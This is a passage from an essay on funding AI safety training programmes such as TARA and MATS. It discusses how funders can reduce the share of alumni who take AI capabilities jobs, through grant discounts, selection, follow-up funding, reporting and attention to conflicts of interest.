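| 100 | 0.125% | $19 |
| 10 | 1.25% | $186 |
| 1 | 12.5% | $1,863 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $3,725 |

The discount was too small to be worth calculating at the values of n that Kidd and MATS have suggested, unless TARA's alumni were much more likely than MATS's to go into capabilities work.

Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund applied a larger discount to a $72,827 grant for a workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI company. He had doubts about its chief executive's judgment, about giving the company more influence, and about whether it would have run the workshop anyway. According to Bergal and colleagues, he estimated that these concerns made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he didn't claim that the figure was reliable. The fund made the grant. Funders can therefore put a rough number on such concerns, and they could do the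 same for capabilities jobs.

Even a large discount is a poor reason to give a programme less money. If Kidd had withheld a quarter of TARA's grant, the programme might have had to cut its teaching assistant's hours, and its participants would have been just as likely to take capabilities jobs. A discount is more useful for deciding which programmes to fund. In a hypothetical case, a funder supports any programme that does at least ten units of good per $1,000. One programme does 12 units before a 25% discount and nine after it, so the funder should turn it down. Another does 30 before and 22.5 after, so it should get its full budget.

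Refusing a grant also changes little if someone else will pay. Kidd often considers this when making his grants. When he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a research programme for academics from other fields, he noted that it had a large budget and a good track record, so his money mattered less there than at a smaller project. MATS could probably replace any single small donor. But TARA's first cohort depended entirely on Kidd, which gave him much more power to set conditions than the size of the grant suggests.

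### What a funder can ask a programme to change

Kidd asked for a change in selection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many good applicants a programme has. Suppose that of 100 people a programme would otherwise accept, ten would go into capabilities and 90 into safety. The programme adds an essay about motives and rejects 13 of them, four who would have gone into capabilities and nine who would have gone into safety. If it leaves those places empty, it loses nine safety workers to avoid four capabilities workers, which is a bad trade at a ratio of 1:10. If it fills them with equally able people who pass the same screen, it ends up with about 93 people in safety and seven in capabilities. MATS can screen this way because it turns away the great majority of its applicants, but TARA, with 46 applicants for 21 places, had less room to do so.

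These numbers are valid only if an essay can identify some of the people who will take capabilities jobs, and nobody has shown that it can. Applicants who read the same forums as the assessors will also know what to write. A funder could at least ask the programme to record its assessments of applicants' motives, so that someone can compare them with the jobs those applicants hold three years later.

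The choice of mentors might matter as much, because mentors write the references. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received 78 mentor applications and recruited a team of expert advisers to choose among them. It looks for people with a record of high-quality research or strong endorsements from other alignment researchers. Those are good criteria for research, but they don't cover where a mentor's fellows tend to work afterwards. A funder could ask for that information for each mentor, and pay for extra places with mentors whose fellows usually stay in safety.

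Some funders steer people towards particular subjects. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) describes 21 topics in technical safety, stars the ones the funder prefers, and warns applicants that the bar will be high for others. The Vitalik fellowship for doctoral students is stricter and funds only people who work on AI existential safety and have an academic adviser who confirms support for this. MATS requires fellows, a month into the main programme, to submit a plan that explains which danger they are targeting and how their project would reduce it.

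Conditions like these control what someone works on during the grant. They do much less to limit what the person can do later, since capabilities jobs use the same skills. Those skills are also hard to remove from a course without ruining it. TARA's first cohort skipped reinforcement learning for lack of time, and several participants asked for it. Safety researchers need to understand the method, and companies use it to make their models more capable.

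Alumni get placement help when they are choosing a job. TARA's organisers admitted that they had given too little support after the course and should have guided people towards firmer next steps. MATS did more for fellows on its 2024 extension. It says it arranged for those in London to visit Google DeepMind's offices, where they could meet safety researchers and pitch projects. Cancelling such visits could backfire, even for a funder who worries about capabilities and might prefer visits to nonprofits and government institutes. A fellow who meets a company's safety researchers may be more likely to apply to that team than to any other at the company.

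The best argument that funders can keep people out of capabilities jobs is that some might not take them if they had follow-up funding. In the 2023 discussion, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said they knew people who were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because those were the only jobs they could find that were close to safety and offered a little security. The manager suspected that many of the people the fund wanted to support but couldn't afford to would be much less likely to join a frontier company if the fund paid them. This fits Kane's suspicion that MATS extends its programme partly so that fellows don't have to take the first well-paid job they see. However, the manager was speaking for a fund that was trying to raise money, and didn't say how many people this applied to.

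More money could also have the opposite effect at the margin. Another manager expected a richer fund to give more grants to promising beginners to build their skills. The manager thought these grants were worth making, even though they would be more likely to help capabilities than grants to people who could already get a job at Anthropic but chose not to.

The fund's $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom is an example of successful follow-up funding, since he now leads a team at the AI Security Institute. His success doesn't show that the money kept him out of capabilities work, because the evaluator expected that without the grant he would look first for other funding and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation. The evaluator encouraged him to apply for such jobs anyway.

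A funder that wants to compete with companies for alumni has to decide how much to pay. Habryka used a rule of thumb of 30% below an industry salary, to avoid losing talented people to industry without attracting applicants who mainly wanted easy money. He thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more to cover insurance, taxes and administration. A self-employed grantee who could earn $200,000 in industry would therefore get $168,000–196,000 a year. That is a lot to pay to prevent one year of capabilities work, particularly if the company hires someone almost as good, so the grant makes sense only if the safety research is worth most of the price.

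### What to measure afterwards

A reporting requirement is probably the easiest condition a funder can set, and Kidd has used one elsewhere. When he helped fund a researcher's planned analysis of the impact of AI safety organisations, he asked for the main results to go into a public database where others could find mistakes. He could have asked TARA to publish how many of its 21 participants were doing safety work, capabilities work or something else after a year, and how many it couldn't trace.

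Funders are used to looking for successes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that because a few big successes account for most of the value of giving, a few examples can prove that its programme works. One example is the $143,000 that Kidd and three other regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus has since merged with another organisation and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

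That reasoning is fair if the worst a grant can do is waste money. If a grant can do serious harm, a funder also has to look for its worst results, which a list of successes won't include. The funder should ask about founders and other unusually influential alumni by name instead of relying on a percentage.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after more than 820 grants and will be replaced by the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which runs both, has promised that the new fund will publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why. Its grants will typically be under $150,000 and will often go to new projects. If it supports a project that trains people, it could report what the evaluator thought about capabilities jobs and, a year later, how many alumni had taken one.

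### Who makes the judgment

Kidd declared several connections to TARA. He was an unpaid adviser to the organisation behind it, and Kyriacos had recently invited him to speak at a conference. He also co-leads MATS, which TARA hopes to prepare its graduates for, so a successful TARA could send MATS better applicants. He later became an adviser to TARA itself. These connections don't make the grant a bad one, and they helped him judge the organisers and the local talent. But Kidd, who decided that capabilities jobs were a manageable risk at TARA, also helps run MATS, which faces the same criticism.

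Kidd is unusually open about his conflicts of interest. When he explained his grant for the impact analysis, he said that his future as a regrantor probably depends on the success of projects he has funded. He funded only part of the analysis, partly to reduce this conflict. He has also said that he would fund a "GiveWell for AI safety", an independent organisation that evaluates charities, if it weren't for his obvious conflict of interest. Someone who doesn't run a programme would be a better funder for it.

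The field is so small that two funders' opinions may not be independent. Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and originally evaluated the fund's $316,000 grant to MATS. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. MATS is now among the biggest grantees of her team at Coefficient Giving. She may have been right about MATS every time, but a new donor who sees both funders' support should give the second approval less weight than the first.

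Donors can also have a financial interest in AI companies. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz had taken part, so the money behind two of the field's main funders belongs to early investors in a frontier company. AI companies also give directly. UK AISI reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available through a programme of alignment research grants. The institute's staff assess the applications, so OpenAI has less influence than if it chose the projects itself.

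A donor who owns shares in an AI company gains very little money from any one training grant. If the donor owns $10 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and an alumnus makes the company worth $10 million more, the donor gains $100. A more realistic danger is that people who became rich from an AI company tend to think well of it. They may sincerely believe that joining it does no harm, and favour programmes that send people there over programmes that train its critics.

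This will matter more as AI fortunes grow. EA Funds cites an estimate that these fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving, with much of the early money going to make the transition to advanced AI go well. One commenter on Bergal's post argued for funding training now, because donations from Anthropic's staff will soon make good people scarcer than money. That may be true, but the programmes would then be expanding just as their funding came to depend more on the companies that hire their alumni.

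The Long-Term Future Fund used to argue for funders outside the AI companies, partly because of the companies' growing influence on the field. It wasn't opposed in principle to taking money from their employees, although one manager said in 2023 that it hadn't received much. EA Funds is seeking large and small donations for the fund's successor, and could publish what share comes from people with a stake in a frontier company.

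One commenter outlined a different objection that a sceptic of MATS could raise. If a programme's main effect is to recruit and train staff for extremely rich companies, it's unclear why charities should spend scarce money on it. Some of these companies already run their own fellowships, and if they paid for the training, charitable money could go to people entering governments and nonprofits. But a company that pays for a programme would have more say over whom the programme selects and what it teaches, including how it advises fellows who are deciding whether to work at that company. A charitable funder who still pays to train people for company safety teams gives the programme some independence from those companies, and should check that the programme uses it.
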